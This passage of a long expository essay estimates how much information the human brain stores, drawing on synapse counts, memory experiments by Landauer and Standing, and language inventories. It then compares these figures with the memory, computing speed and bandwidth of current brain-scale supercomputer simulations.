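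*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* applies the rule for states and bits to both the strength of a synapse and its location. Strength can hold at most log<sub>2</sub>(number of possible strengths) bits, and location at most log<sub>2</sub>(number of possible targets). With a million possible targets, the limit for location is 20 bits, more than four times the limit for 26 strengths. That would be 375 terabytes across the neocortex. But a synapse can form only where an axon passes close to a dendrite, so far fewer targets are available. With ten possible targets, the limit for location is 3.3 bits, or 62 terabytes across the neocortex.

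Willshaw's network shows how this could work. When it is full, half its switches are off and contribute nothing to recall. Without them, the network would recall the same 540,000 bits with 500,000 synapses instead of a million. The information per synapse would double to about 1.1 bits, all of it stored in which synapses exist, since the remaining ones are identical. Andreas Knoblauch, Günther Palm and Friedrich Sommer showed in 2010 that the information per synapse in such networks can grow with the logarithm of the network's size, so it has no fixed ceiling like 0.69 bits.

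These upper limits assume an ideal observer who can see every synapse. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* therefore also examines how much a network could retrieve through the activity of its neurons, which is always less. Growing a new synapse in the right place is probably slower than strengthening an existing one, so this kind of storage may suit memories that the brain builds gradually. If genes or chance determined where a synapse grew, its location stores no memory. A capacity estimate should therefore include only the locations that experience has selected, and nobody knows how many there are.

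### Memory inside cells

A more radical objection is that memories may not be stored mainly in synapses. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel argues that animals learn quantities, such as the time between a signal and a puff of air, and later use them in calculations. A synapse's strength reflects many past events combined, so he doubts that the brain could recover a particular number from it. He proposes that neurons store numbers in molecules, perhaps in a code like that of DNA or RNA.

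In support, Gallistel cites experiments on Purkinje cells, which are large neurons in the cerebellum. Researchers in Sweden directly stimulated the fibers leading to these cells, then sent a second signal after a fixed delay. The cells learned to pause their firing at the right time. Since the stimulation contained no information about the delay, the researchers concluded that the timing came from inside the cell.

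Molecular storage could greatly change the estimate. With 1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and 16 billion neurons, the cortex has about 9,400 synapses per neuron. At 4.7 bits each, these hold about 44,000 bits. A molecule with a four-letter code stores two bits per letter, so a single strand of 22,000 letters could hold as much as all of a neuron's synapses. Many human genes are longer than that. If neurons could write and read such strands, we could infer little about the brain's capacity from the number of synapses.

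Defenders of the synaptic view can cite decades of experiments, and *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (2026) lists several. Synapses in the sea slug *Aplysia* change when the animal learns. In mammals, certain patterns of activity strengthen or weaken synapses for long periods, and mice that learn to fear a sound show such strengthening in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. These findings link synapses to learning, but they don't rule out a second memory store inside the cell.

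Gallistel's proposal has less direct support. Nobody has found the molecule, or shown how a neuron would write a number into it and turn that number back into pulses. The delay that a Purkinje cell learns could also depend on the speed of chemical reactions in the cell, with no written code. These experiments also involve little information. Telling a hundred delays apart takes fewer than seven bits, which two synapses with 26 strengths each could hold.

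## Estimating what people have learned from their behavior

Psychologists can estimate how much a person has learned without knowing whether synapses or molecules store it. They usually measure how many bits people keep from each second of study, multiply by the number of seconds in a lifetime, and subtract what people forget.

According to *On Counting Wisps* (2015), a blog post about the brain's storage capacity, the English scientist Robert Hooke was the first to attempt such an estimate, in the seventeenth century. He multiplied the speed of his own thinking by his lifespan to get two billion bits, but estimated only 100 million for the average person. Someone must have converted his figures to bits later, since the unit wasn't defined until the 1940s. Two billion seconds is about 63 years, so Hooke's figure for himself amounts to roughly one bit per second over a lifetime.

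Von Neumann's 10<sup>20</sup> bits come from the same kind of multiplication. He supposed that each of 10<sup>10</sup> neurons takes in 14 signals per second, and that a life lasts about two billion seconds:

10<sup>10</sup> neurons × 14 signals per second × 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 2.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits

He also assumed that the brain loses none of these signals. His total is 140 billion times Hooke's. The two men used nearly the same lifespan, so the difference comes from the rate. The accuracy of this kind of estimate therefore depends on accurately measuring what people keep.

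### Landauer's two bits per second

Landauer measured that rate with memory tests. Merkle describes him as treating memory like a telephone line from the past to the future and comparing what went in with what came out. Landauer reanalyzed experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes or days later they took a test, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions, because even a vague memory can be enough to pick out the right answer.

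People can answer some questions correctly without having studied the material. Landauer therefore often compared a group that had seen the material with a group that had not, and counted only the difference. Suppose a test asks for a word missing from a text. People who have never read the text guess the word correctly one time in four, so learning it would give them log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits. People who read the text yesterday get the word right half the time, so learning it would give them only log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit. The difference of one bit is the information they remember from reading the text.

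When Landauer divided the bits by the study time, he got nearly the same rate for every kind of material, about two bits per second. For someone who reads three words per second, this is two-thirds of a bit per word. Over 70 years with 16 waking hours a day, the sum is:

70 years × 365.25 days × 57,600 seconds = 1.47 billion seconds

1.47 billion seconds × 2 bits = 2.9 billion bits, or about 370 megabytes

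This still assumes that people never lose anything they have kept long enough to pass the test. A simple way to allow for forgetting is to suppose that a person adds *R* bits each year and loses a constant fraction *λ* of everything in memory. After *t* years, the content is

*M* = (*R* ÷ *λ*) × (1 − e<sup>−*λt*</sup>)

At two bits per second, *R* is 42 million bits per year. The rates of loss below are illustrations, not measurements:

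| Loss per year | Content after 70 years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9 billion bits (370 MB) |
| 2 percent | 1.6 billion bits (200 MB) |
| 4 percent | 1 billion bits (120 MB) |
| 10 percent | 420 million bits (53 MB) |

At a forgetting rate of 10 percent, old memories eventually disappear as fast as new ones arrive, so the total nearly stops growing. It is still only seven times smaller than it would be with no forgetting. Real forgetting is fast at first and then slows down, but a more accurate curve is unlikely to change the estimate of a billion bits a thousandfold in either direction.

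Landauer estimated the total in several ways, and all his estimates came out at around a billion bits. Some used measured rates of input and loss. Others started from what people can do and estimated how much information that would require. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes one such estimate, in which Landauer used a dictionary study to estimate how many words Stanford students knew and calculated that the sounds of each word would take 30 to 50 bits.

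This agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement between Kurzweil's two counts, because Landauer started from test scores. But any methods that rely on the same two bits per second will share its errors. The lifetime sum may be too high, because the rate comes from people who were trying to learn, and people don't study for 16 hours a day. But the sum also omits anything the tests failed to detect. Merkle considered the estimate accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

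*Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (Hunter, 1988) criticized Landauer's estimate, and Landauer replied in the same issue of the journal with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). His figure was for how much people had learned, not how much they could store. He had expected storage capacity to be far larger, and in his first paper he speculated that the surplus allows people to retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively.

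### Ten thousand pictures

Some of the most impressive scores in memory research come from experiments with pictures. In *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, Standing (1973) showed five students 2,000 photographs a day for five days, each for five seconds. Most of the photographs resembled ordinary snapshots. Right after the last session, the students saw 160 pairs of pictures, each with one old picture and one new, and chose the one that looked more familiar. They averaged 27.2 errors, so they were right 83 percent of the time.

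A person who remembered nothing would still get half the pairs right. Every error therefore suggests one lucky guess somewhere else, and Standing corrected for this with the formula

*M* = *S* × (*T* − 2*E*) ÷ *T*

where *S* is the number of pictures shown, *T* the number of test pairs and *E* the number of errors. For the 10,000 pictures this gives 10,000 × (160 − 54.4) ÷ 160 = 6,600 pictures retained.

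Standing found no limit on how many pictures people could retain, because as he showed them more, the percentage retained fell slowly but the number retained kept rising. He calculated that people would retain 731,400 out of a million striking pictures, such as a dog holding a pipe in its mouth. However, he had tested at most 1,000 pictures of this kind, so the calculation extends his curve a thousandfold. After 1,000 ordinary pictures, the typical participant retained about 770, but one unusual participant retained only 250.

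To convert such scores to bits, Landauer imagined that each picture leaves a random code in memory. A code of *b* bits can take 2<sup>*b*</sup> values. If a person has stored *N* codes, a new picture will sometimes match one of them by accident. Both pictures in the pair then look familiar, and the person has to guess. In the simplest version of this model,

error rate = ½ × (1 − e<sup>−*N* ÷ 2<sup>*b*</sup></sup>)

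Standing's error rate of 17 percent for 10,000 pictures requires about 24,000 possible codes, or 14.6 bits per picture.

In 2008 the psychologist Timothy Brady and colleagues tested memory for finer detail. They showed people 2,500 objects for three seconds each, then asked which of two objects they had seen. People were right 92 percent of the time when the other object was of a different kind, 88 percent when it was another example of the same kind, and 87 percent when it was the same object in a different state or position. Under the random-code model, 92 percent accuracy implies 13.8 bits per object, which allows 2<sup>13.8</sup>, or about 14,000, different codes. Mollica and Piantadosi describe this as a capacity of 14,000 unique items, but the number of codes doesn't limit how many pictures a person can remember.

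The same formula works for two earlier experiments that Standing describes, one by Roger Shepard in 1967 and one by Standing and two colleagues in 1970:

| Experiment | Pictures | Seconds each | Correct | Bits per picture | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shepard | 612 | about 6 | 98% | 13.9 | 2.3 |
| Standing | 1,000 | 5 | 88.5% | 11.9 | 2.4 |
| Brady and colleagues | 2,500 | 3 | 92% | 13.8 | 4.6 |
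| Standing and two colleagues | 2,560 | 5 or 10 | 90% | 13.5 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| Standing | 10,000 | 5 | 83% | 14.6 | 2.9 |

Most of the rates are close to Landauer's two bits per second. The totals are small, since 2,500 objects at 13.8 bits each come to about 4,300 bytes, less than the text on one printed sheet.

These bit counts depend on the assumed code as well as on the scores. A list of 10,000 codes at 14.6 bits each takes 146,000 bits. A row of 24,000 switches, one for each possible code, could replace the list. Seeing a picture turns on the switch for its code, and a picture later looks familiar if its switch is already on. The switches make the same errors as the list but take only 24,000 bits, or 2.4 per picture. So the 83 percent score doesn't prove that Standing's students kept even three bits of each picture.

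They probably kept much more, because a recognition test can measure only as much information as its answers can convey. A choice between two pictures can convey at most one bit. In a second experiment, Standing showed four people sets of 100 pictures and tested them two days later with sequences of 2 to 32 pictures, each containing only one picture they had seen before. They found the old picture 98 percent of the time among two and 92 percent of the time among 32. Allowing for errors, an answer conveys 0.9 bits with two pictures and 4.2 bits with 32. The harder test therefore measured nearly five times as much information from equally good memories.

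If Brady had paired each object in his test only with an object of a different kind, the results would not have shown that people also remembered which example they had seen and what position it was in. A score on a recognition test therefore sets a lower bound on how much information people kept.

### The size of a language

For language, researchers can list what a person must know. Mollica and Piantadosi do this for an adult English speaker, estimate the bits for each item, and multiply by the number of items. They define the information learned as the uncertainty before learning minus the uncertainty after it.

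One cue that distinguishes *p* from *b* is the delay between opening the lips and starting to vibrate the vocal cords. Mollica and Piantadosi assume that a newborn would consider any delay within a range of 400 milliseconds equally likely. If experience narrows this range to about 50 milliseconds, the child has reduced the possibilities by a factor of eight and learned three bits, which is their result for sounds such as *p*. Identifying most consonants takes several cues, and they settle on 15 bits for each of 50 speech sounds.

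| What the speaker knows | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 50 × 15 = 750 | 1,500 |
| Forms of words | 200,000 | 40,000 × 10 = 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 554,000 | 40,000 × 300 = 12 million | 40 million |
| Frequencies of words | 40,000 | 40,000 × 2 = 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| **Total** | **794,000 (0.1 MB)** | **12.5 million (1.6 MB)** | **40.8 million (5.1 MB)** |

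The 40,000 items in the middle rows are words and idioms. A speaker has to store each word's sequence of sounds, but some sequences are much more likely in English than others. A statistical model based only on how often each sound occurs needs 43 bits for an average word, while one that also uses the three preceding sounds needs 16. Mollica and Piantadosi expected better models to reduce this further and chose 10 bits as their best guess.

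In an experiment on word frequency, 251 people judged which of two words was more common and were right 76.6 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that people distinguish about four levels of frequency, which takes two bits per word.

Their figure for syntax comes from 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the main constructions of English. A listener has to work out which words in a sentence belong together. Three words can be grouped in two ways, so the right grouping is worth one bit. Eleven words can be grouped in 16,796 ways, so the right grouping is worth about 14 bits. If the sentences share no structure, the bits for all of them add up to 697. On this estimate, all of syntax takes less space than the meanings of three words.

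Meanings account for 96 percent of the best guess and are the hardest part to measure. Mollica and Piantadosi treat meanings as regions in a space of 300 dimensions. Before learning the word "accordion", a child knows nothing about where its meaning lies. Afterward the child has narrowed it down to a small region, perhaps without being sure whether a concertina counts. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that this narrowing takes about one bit per dimension, based on distances between words in WordNet, a database of word relationships.

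For the lower bound, they assume instead that children are born with all 40,000 meanings and only have to match them to the right words. There are 40,000! ways to do this, so learning the right one takes log<sub>2</sub>(40,000!), or about 554,000 bits.

The formula behind the best guess appears to give a result that is too low by a factor of two. Mollica and Piantadosi calculate the information in a meaning as (*N* ÷ 2) × log<sub>2</sub>(*R* ÷ *r*), where *N* is the number of dimensions and *R* and *r* are the standard deviations of the bell curves before and after learning. For standard deviations, the multiplier should be *N*. Correcting this would raise the best guess to about 3 megabytes and the upper bound to about 10. They wanted only an order of magnitude, so a factor of two matters little.

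More importantly, 300 bits of meaning are enough to place an accordion near a concertina and far from a giraffe, but they don't include the sound of the instrument or the memory of an uncle who played it. Mollica and Piantadosi also leave out conversational habits, intonation, familiar sequences of words, and the voices and accents of particular speakers. A broader definition of word knowledge could yield a much larger number. According to *On Counting Wisps*, Landauer used a different method in a 2002 conference talk to estimate a person's word knowledge at 400 million bits, or 50 megabytes.

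Still, the inventory is compatible with Landauer's rate of learning. Learning 12.5 million bits over 18 years means learning about 1,900 bits per day. At two bits per second, a child awake for 16 hours would keep 115,000 bits. Language would take up less than 2 percent of what the child learns, leaving the rest for faces, places, events and everything the child later forgets.

### Ten bits per second

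Another approach is to look for an upper limit on what people can take in, since they cannot remember information that never reached them. Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements of human performance in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and found that most were near 10 bits per second.

Their main example is a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character conveys only about one bit, so the typist handles 10 bits per second. Meister explained in an interview with The Transmitter that the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which corresponds to 10 bits because log<sub>2</sub> 1,000 is about 10.

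In some competitions, people also have to remember what they see. One champion memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second. Another studied a shuffled deck of cards for 12.74 seconds and later recalled the order of all 52. A deck has about 2<sup>226</sup> possible orders, so this champion took in 226 bits, or 17.7 per second. In blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions, players memorize the cube before they cover their eyes. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, at 11.8 bits per second.

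Zheng and Meister turn the rate into a limit on lifetime learning by assuming that a person takes in 10 bits every second for 100 years, never sleeps and never forgets:

3.16 billion seconds × 10 bits = 3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, or just under 4 gigabytes

They describe this as the pace of a champion card memorizer, but at 17.7 bits per second the total would be 7 gigabytes, and both figures are generous. Landauer's estimate, which assumed two bits per second for 16 waking hours a day over 70 years, was about a tenth of theirs because he counted only what people retained.

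Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, infers from the 4-gigabyte estimate that the brain must interleave different memories on a massive scale. This does not follow, because a brain with far more capacity than it needs could also store its memories separately or keep many copies of each.

The simplest objection to the figure of 10 bits per second is that some of Zheng and Meister's own examples are faster. They list 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognizing objects and 39 for speech. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites about 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech but only about 13 for its words. A listener who knows the language can predict many of the sounds, so they convey less information than the higher figure suggests. Even at 50 bits per second, a century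 without sleep would add up to less than 20 gigabytes.

Photographic memory would be a more serious exception. In 1970, researchers reported that one woman could combine two patterns of random dots shown to her on different days and see the three-dimensional shape that appears only when the patterns overlap. Each pattern had 10,000 dots and she saw it for two minutes, so she would have needed to take in close to 100 bits per second. Zheng and Meister doubt the report because no later study has supported it. They also point out that anyone with such a memory would easily win the digit-memorizing contests.

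They apply similar arithmetic to an artist who draws detailed cityscapes after a helicopter ride. If he correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have remembered about 10,000 bits, or about 4 bits per second over a 45-minute flight. Viewers can't easily tell which details he remembered and which he made up, so he may have remembered much less than the drawings suggest.

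The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought. Researchers disagree mostly about processes other than conscious thought. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, also found the argument about conscious tasks convincing, but he thinks unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

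*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measurement misses such processes because it counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. Pressing a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so a typist's control over the force of each finger adds nothing to the rate. That makes sense for measuring typing, but it leaves out finger control that the typist had to learn.

### What the tests miss

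A high rate of unconscious processing would not by itself mean that people store more. The signals that keep a walker upright may be like the nerve impulses in von Neumann's estimate, which the brain uses once and discards. To estimate memory, we need to know how much a person had to learn to walk, and we cannot infer that from rates of performance.

Suppose a darts player practices until her throws spread an eighth as far as before, both horizontally and vertically. Each throw now conveys six more bits about where she was aiming, three for each direction. But she could have improved this much by learning either a few corrections to an old movement or thousands of new settings for the timing of her muscles. Landauer's estimate leaves out such skills.

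Experience also tunes perception without our noticing. Zheng and Meister argue that this tuning requires very little information, and they give the example of kittens that researchers raised among vertical stripes. These kittens saw lines only within a range of about 40 degrees, instead of the usual 180, and the wiring of their visual cortex partly adapted. Learning the new range takes log<sub>2</sub>(180 ÷ 40), or about two bits. The brain does not have to learn the statistics of natural scenes separately for each point in the visual field, because they are much the same everywhere.

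The argument is convincing for regularities as simple as the angle of a line. Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of 750 bits for all the speech sounds of English also suggests that some kinds of perceptual learning need little space. But a radiologist who can spot a tumor, or a man who recognizes dozens of friends by their footsteps, has learned many specific distinctions that don't follow from any general rule. Nobody has counted these distinctions, and people often can't describe them well enough for an experimenter to write questions that test them.

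A test can also miss ordinary knowledge. A student in Standing's experiment might have remembered the hum of the projector, the chair that wobbled and the order of some of the pictures, but Standing did not ask about these. Experimenters can also overestimate what people have stored if they count answers that people infer as separate memories. Most people can say at once that a penguin has a liver, although they have probably never learned it as a separate fact. They work it out from what they know about animals.

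If the unmeasured skills and knowledge were ten times as large as Landauer's billion bits, a person's learned content would be about 1.4 gigabytes. The total would reach Kurzweil's 21.6 gigabytes only if the unmeasured part were more than 170 times as large as Landauer's figure.

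## Which figure a machine must match, and how fast it must read it

An engineer planning an artificial neocortex has to know which of the estimates to provide for, and that depends on what each one measures:

| Quantity | What the estimate covers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Learned content | English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.6 MB |
| Learned content | Everything an adult remembers (Landauer) | 125 MB |
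| Learned content, upper limit | A century at 10 bits per second (Zheng and Meister) | 4 GB |
| Inherited design | The human genome | Less than 1 GB |
| Model size | 300 million recognizers (Kurzweil, 2012) | 21.6 GB |
| Model size | 10 million chunks (Kurzweil, 2005) | 1.25 TB |
| Storage capacity | 0.16 bits per synapse (Staelin and Staelin) | 3 TB |
| Storage capacity | 4.7 bits per synapse (Bartol and colleagues) | 88 TB |
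| Description of one brain | Address and strength of every synapse in the neocortex | 1.3 PB |
| Description of one brain | Chemical state of every connection as well (Kurzweil, 2005) | 125 PB |
| Lifetime traffic | All nerve impulses (von Neumann) | 35,000 PB |

Landauer's 10<sup>9</sup> bits and the 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits that follow from Bartol and colleagues' measurements can both be right. Landauer's figure comes from memory tests, which cannot detect unused capacity. Bartol and colleagues measured synapses under a microscope, where one whose size records an experience cannot be distinguished from one whose size records nothing. Together, the two figures imply that an adult has learned about one bit for every 700,000 that the synapses of the neocortex could hold.

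### What the surplus could be for

Landauer thought this surplus might be what makes human recall so flexible. An invented example shows how retrieval could take up that much room. Suppose a person's billion bits consist of 10 million items of 100 bits each. A plain list of the items would fit in a billion bits, but finding the one that goes with a smell or half a name would mean searching the whole list. If the memory also kept one bit for each pair of items, to mark whether one should bring the other to mind, it would need another

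10,000,000 × 10,000,000 ÷ 2 = 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits,

or 50,000 times the content. Any item could then lead directly to every related one. If the marks follow from the items themselves, they contain no new information, just as an index adds no facts to a book. The person's learned content would still be a billion bits.

Hopfield's network supports a modest version of the conjecture. A network of 1,000 neurons is full at about 140 patterns, when even a perfect cue gives a signal-to-noise ratio of only 2.7. With 10 patterns, a perfect cue gives a ratio of 10, and a cue with just 63 percent of the neurons in the right state (chance is 50 percent) still starts recall with a ratio of 2.7. Spare capacity therefore helps a network recall patterns from poor cues, which is one part of flexible recall, but it doesn't explain how people notice analogies.

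The surplus may have other causes. The brain may need many synapses per memory because individual synapses are unreliable, or most synapses may do other work, such as detecting edges in an image. A machine might also achieve flexible recall with less storage. A search engine can find a page from almost any word on it, usually with an index no larger than the pages. Landauer's conjecture is a reason to give a machine more storage than its learned content takes up, but we cannot use it to calculate how much more.

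### A machine with human abilities, or a copy of one brain

A machine that can hold a conversation, run a kitchen and learn a trade needs a working model, and nobody knows how small that model could be. The other estimates give only rough limits. The machine probably needs at least Landauer's 125 megabytes, because it would have to know most of what a competent adult knows. If a copy of every synapse in the neocortex would serve as a working model, 1.3 petabytes is enough. These limits differ by a factor of ten million, and Kurzweil's 21.6 gigabytes lies between them.

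A machine meant to copy a particular person's brain needs that brain's actual wiring, so the relevant figure is 1.3 petabytes or more. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating a person and copying their brain with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent an answer. A true copy would have the memory or report that it was missing. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it.

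Engineers could already provide that much memory. The American supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. The harder problem is to obtain the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an image of a human brain detailed enough to trace its synapses would have 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> points. They give the effective speed of the best electron microscopes as 100 to 200 million points per second. At the higher speed, twenty of them would need

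1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> ÷ (20 × 2 × 10<sup>8</sup>) = 3.75 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds, or about 1,200 years.

At one byte per point, the images would take 150,000 petabytes, more than 100,000 times as much as the list of synapses researchers would extract from them. Hackaday's *The Challenges Of Simulating A Human Brain On A Supercomputer* (2026) describes a cubic millimeter of human cortex with about 150 million synapses, a millionth of the 1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> in the neocortex.

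### How much memory the largest simulations use

Researchers who lack a real brain's wiring can still simulate a network of the same size with plausible wiring, as several teams recently have. In November 2025, Japanese and American researchers presented a model of a whole mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model covers 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025). GeekWire reports that it has nearly 10 million neurons, each divided into hundreds of compartments, and 26 billion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds.

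The run used 145,728 nodes, the separate computers that make up Fugaku. Each node has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers had at most 4.7 petabytes available, or about 180,000 bytes per synapse. They presumably needed most of the nodes for speed rather than memory.

Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that the model lacks plasticity, the ability of connections to change with experience. It also lacks detailed sensory input and the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. He expects Fugaku could hold a model of a macaque's brain, with 6 billion neurons, but warned that a model of that size would not necessarily be complete or accurate.

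Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated a network the size of the whole human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They used LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their largest run used 18,432 nodes, but the model also ran on 4,608. Each node has 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slower memory, so the model fits into

4,608 × 576 gigabytes = 2.65 petabytes,

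or at most 27 bytes per synapse. An older simulation of a cat's visual cortex, which *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes, ran on a machine with 144 terabytes for 0.887 trillion synapses, or up to 162 bytes each.

Bruno Golosio and colleagues also calculated, in 2025, how large a network the Italian supercomputer Leonardo could simulate. Hackaday gives their result as 3.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> connections, roughly a tenth of the human cortex by their count. Leonardo's graphics processors have about 885 terabytes of memory, or 25 bytes per connection. This figure and the 27 bytes from LineShine are both about four times the six bytes needed to store a connection's address and strength. A running simulation also has to store how long each signal takes to arrive, the current state of every neuron, and an index of the connections.

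Feng and colleagues save memory by discarding a neuron's synapses and generating them again whenever the neuron fires. This works only because their model draws the strengths of the synapses at random and never changes the synapses afterwards. A random-number program always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed, so the regenerated synapses match the originals. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8 percent of the original amount.

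The method works only because the synapses contain no learned information. Despite its 100 trillion synapses, the model's wiring contains little more information than a seed and a set of statistics, many of them from brain scans. A machine that copied a particular brain could not regenerate the effects of that person's experiences from a seed, so it would have to store them.

A German team has also run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cortex, on the supercomputer JUPITER. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* quotes the mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny as saying that researchers can make simulations as large as a brain but cannot simulate the brain itself.

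### How many calculations per second

Enough memory to hold a model is not enough to run it at a useful speed. Kurzweil estimated that a computer needs about 3,000 calculations to update one pattern recognizer, and that the brain goes through about 100 such cycles per second:

300 million recognizers × 3,000 calculations × 100 cycles = 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> calculations per second

He rounded this to 10<sup>14</sup>. On the website of *How to Create a Mind*, he pointed out that the robotics researcher Hans Moravec had reached the same number by a different method. Moravec took the computing power needed for a part of the visual system that programmers had already reproduced, and scaled it up to the whole brain. Kurzweil had earlier allowed for up to 10<sup>16</sup>.

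We can check the 3,000 calculations against the number needed to simulate neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simplest common model of a neuron takes 4 to 40 calculations per millisecond. A hundred such neurons need 400,000 to 4 million calculations per second, not counting their synapses. Kurzweil allows 300,000 per second for a whole recognizer. His figure is therefore too low for simulating neurons, but it could be enough if a recognizer can work without simulating them, as he assumes.

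Other researchers have estimated hardware requirements in quite different ways. In 2007 the Ersatz Brain project, led by the cognitive scientist James Anderson, proposed building a brain-like machine from a million simple processors, each with its own megabyte of memory, for a total of about a terabyte.

Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), compared several methods. One counts the pulses that reach synapses. He assumed 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, an average of 0.1 to 1 pulse per second at each, and 1 to 100 calculations per pulse, for a total of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second. He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is unlikely to be required.

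In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that a single high-end gaming computer of that year could match a person at human speed, once researchers had found the right algorithm and spent a few years improving it. The graphics card he had in mind has 24 gigabytes of memory, so Kurzweil's 21.6 gigabytes would just fit.

| Estimate | Calculations per second | Memory |
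|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10<sup>14</sup> | |
| Kurzweil (2012) | 10<sup>14</sup> | 20 GB |
| Anderson (2007) | | 1 TB |
| Carlsmith (2020) | Probably no more than 10<sup>15</sup> | |
| Byrnes (2023) | About 10<sup>14</sup> | 24 GB |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> | 625 TB to 10<sup>15</sup> TB |

The last row comes from a 2008 roadmap for copying brains, which Zanichelli and colleagues cite. Its range is enormous because it is uncertain how much biological detail a copy must include. The other estimates are for a machine that performs as well as a brain, and most are close to 10<sup>14</sup> or 10<sup>15</sup>. This agreement is not strong evidence, because each estimate depends on a guess about how much of the brain's activity a computer can leave out.

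### How fast the machine must read its memory

In each cycle, a processor must also read the records it is updating. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a machine can read from memory each second. If Kurzweil's machine goes through all its records 100 times per second, it needs

21.6 gigabytes × 100 = 2.16 terabytes per second.

A typical desktop computer of 2012 had two channels of memory that could together deliver at most 25.6 gigabytes per second. It could hold Kurzweil's records, but a single pass through them would take 0.84 seconds instead of a hundredth of a second. Calculation would have been an even tighter limit, since Kurzweil put the speed of a desktop at about 10<sup>10</sup> calculations per second:

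| | Kurzweil's machine | 2012 desktop | One LineShine processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast memory | 21.6 GB | Up to 32 GB | 32 GB |
| Bandwidth per second | 2.16 TB | 0.0256 TB | About 4 TB |
| Calculations per second | 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> |

The desktop had enough memory, as Kurzweil said, but it needed 84 times as much bandwidth and 9,000 times as much computing speed. One of LineShine's processors has nearly twice the necessary bandwidth and two-thirds of the necessary computing speed. A node with two processors meets all three requirements.

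Storing every synapse requires far more:

1.26 petabytes × 100 = 1.26 × 10<sup>17</sup> bytes per second

LineShine could in principle deliver this too. Its 22,680 nodes have a total of 1.45 petabytes of fast memory and can read 1.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> bytes per second. With two calculations per synapse in each cycle, the machine would use about 70 percent of its bandwidth but less than 2 percent of its computing speed, so bandwidth is the limit for a network of this kind. Kurzweil's recognizers are different because each one needs 3,000 calculations for every 72 bytes.

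Feng and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their simulation performed 2.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, about 1 percent of the maximum for the nodes it used. They found that delivering pulses to synapses depends mainly on access to memory. Communication between nodes also limits the speed. The average message contained only 357 bytes, while network links work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes. When they bundled the messages and sent some early, the whole program ran 59 to 262 percent faster.

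These limits may become more important. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak computing speed has been growing by a factor of 3 every two years, memory bandwidth by 1.6 and bandwidth between chips by 1.4. At these rates, speed would increase 243-fold over ten years, but memory bandwidth only about tenfold and bandwidth between chips about fivefold.

In the blog post *Intelligence Is a Memory Problem, Not a Computation Problem*, Sokol (2026) revisits a forecast he made in 2004 from the slow growth of memory bandwidth. He estimated the brain's memory bandwidth at 1 terabyte to 10 petabytes per second, and expected computers to reach the lower figure around 2029 and the upper one around 2100. Nvidia's H100 processor already reads 3.35 terabytes per second, and LineShine exceeds his upper figure many times over. Sokol acknowledges that he did not foresee how much engineers would gain by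 reading from thousands of memory channels at once.

The number of readings per second matters as much as the amount of data. Many brain simulations update every neuron and synapse 10,000 times per second. Reading the 1.26 petabytes at that rate would require about 70 machines like LineShine.

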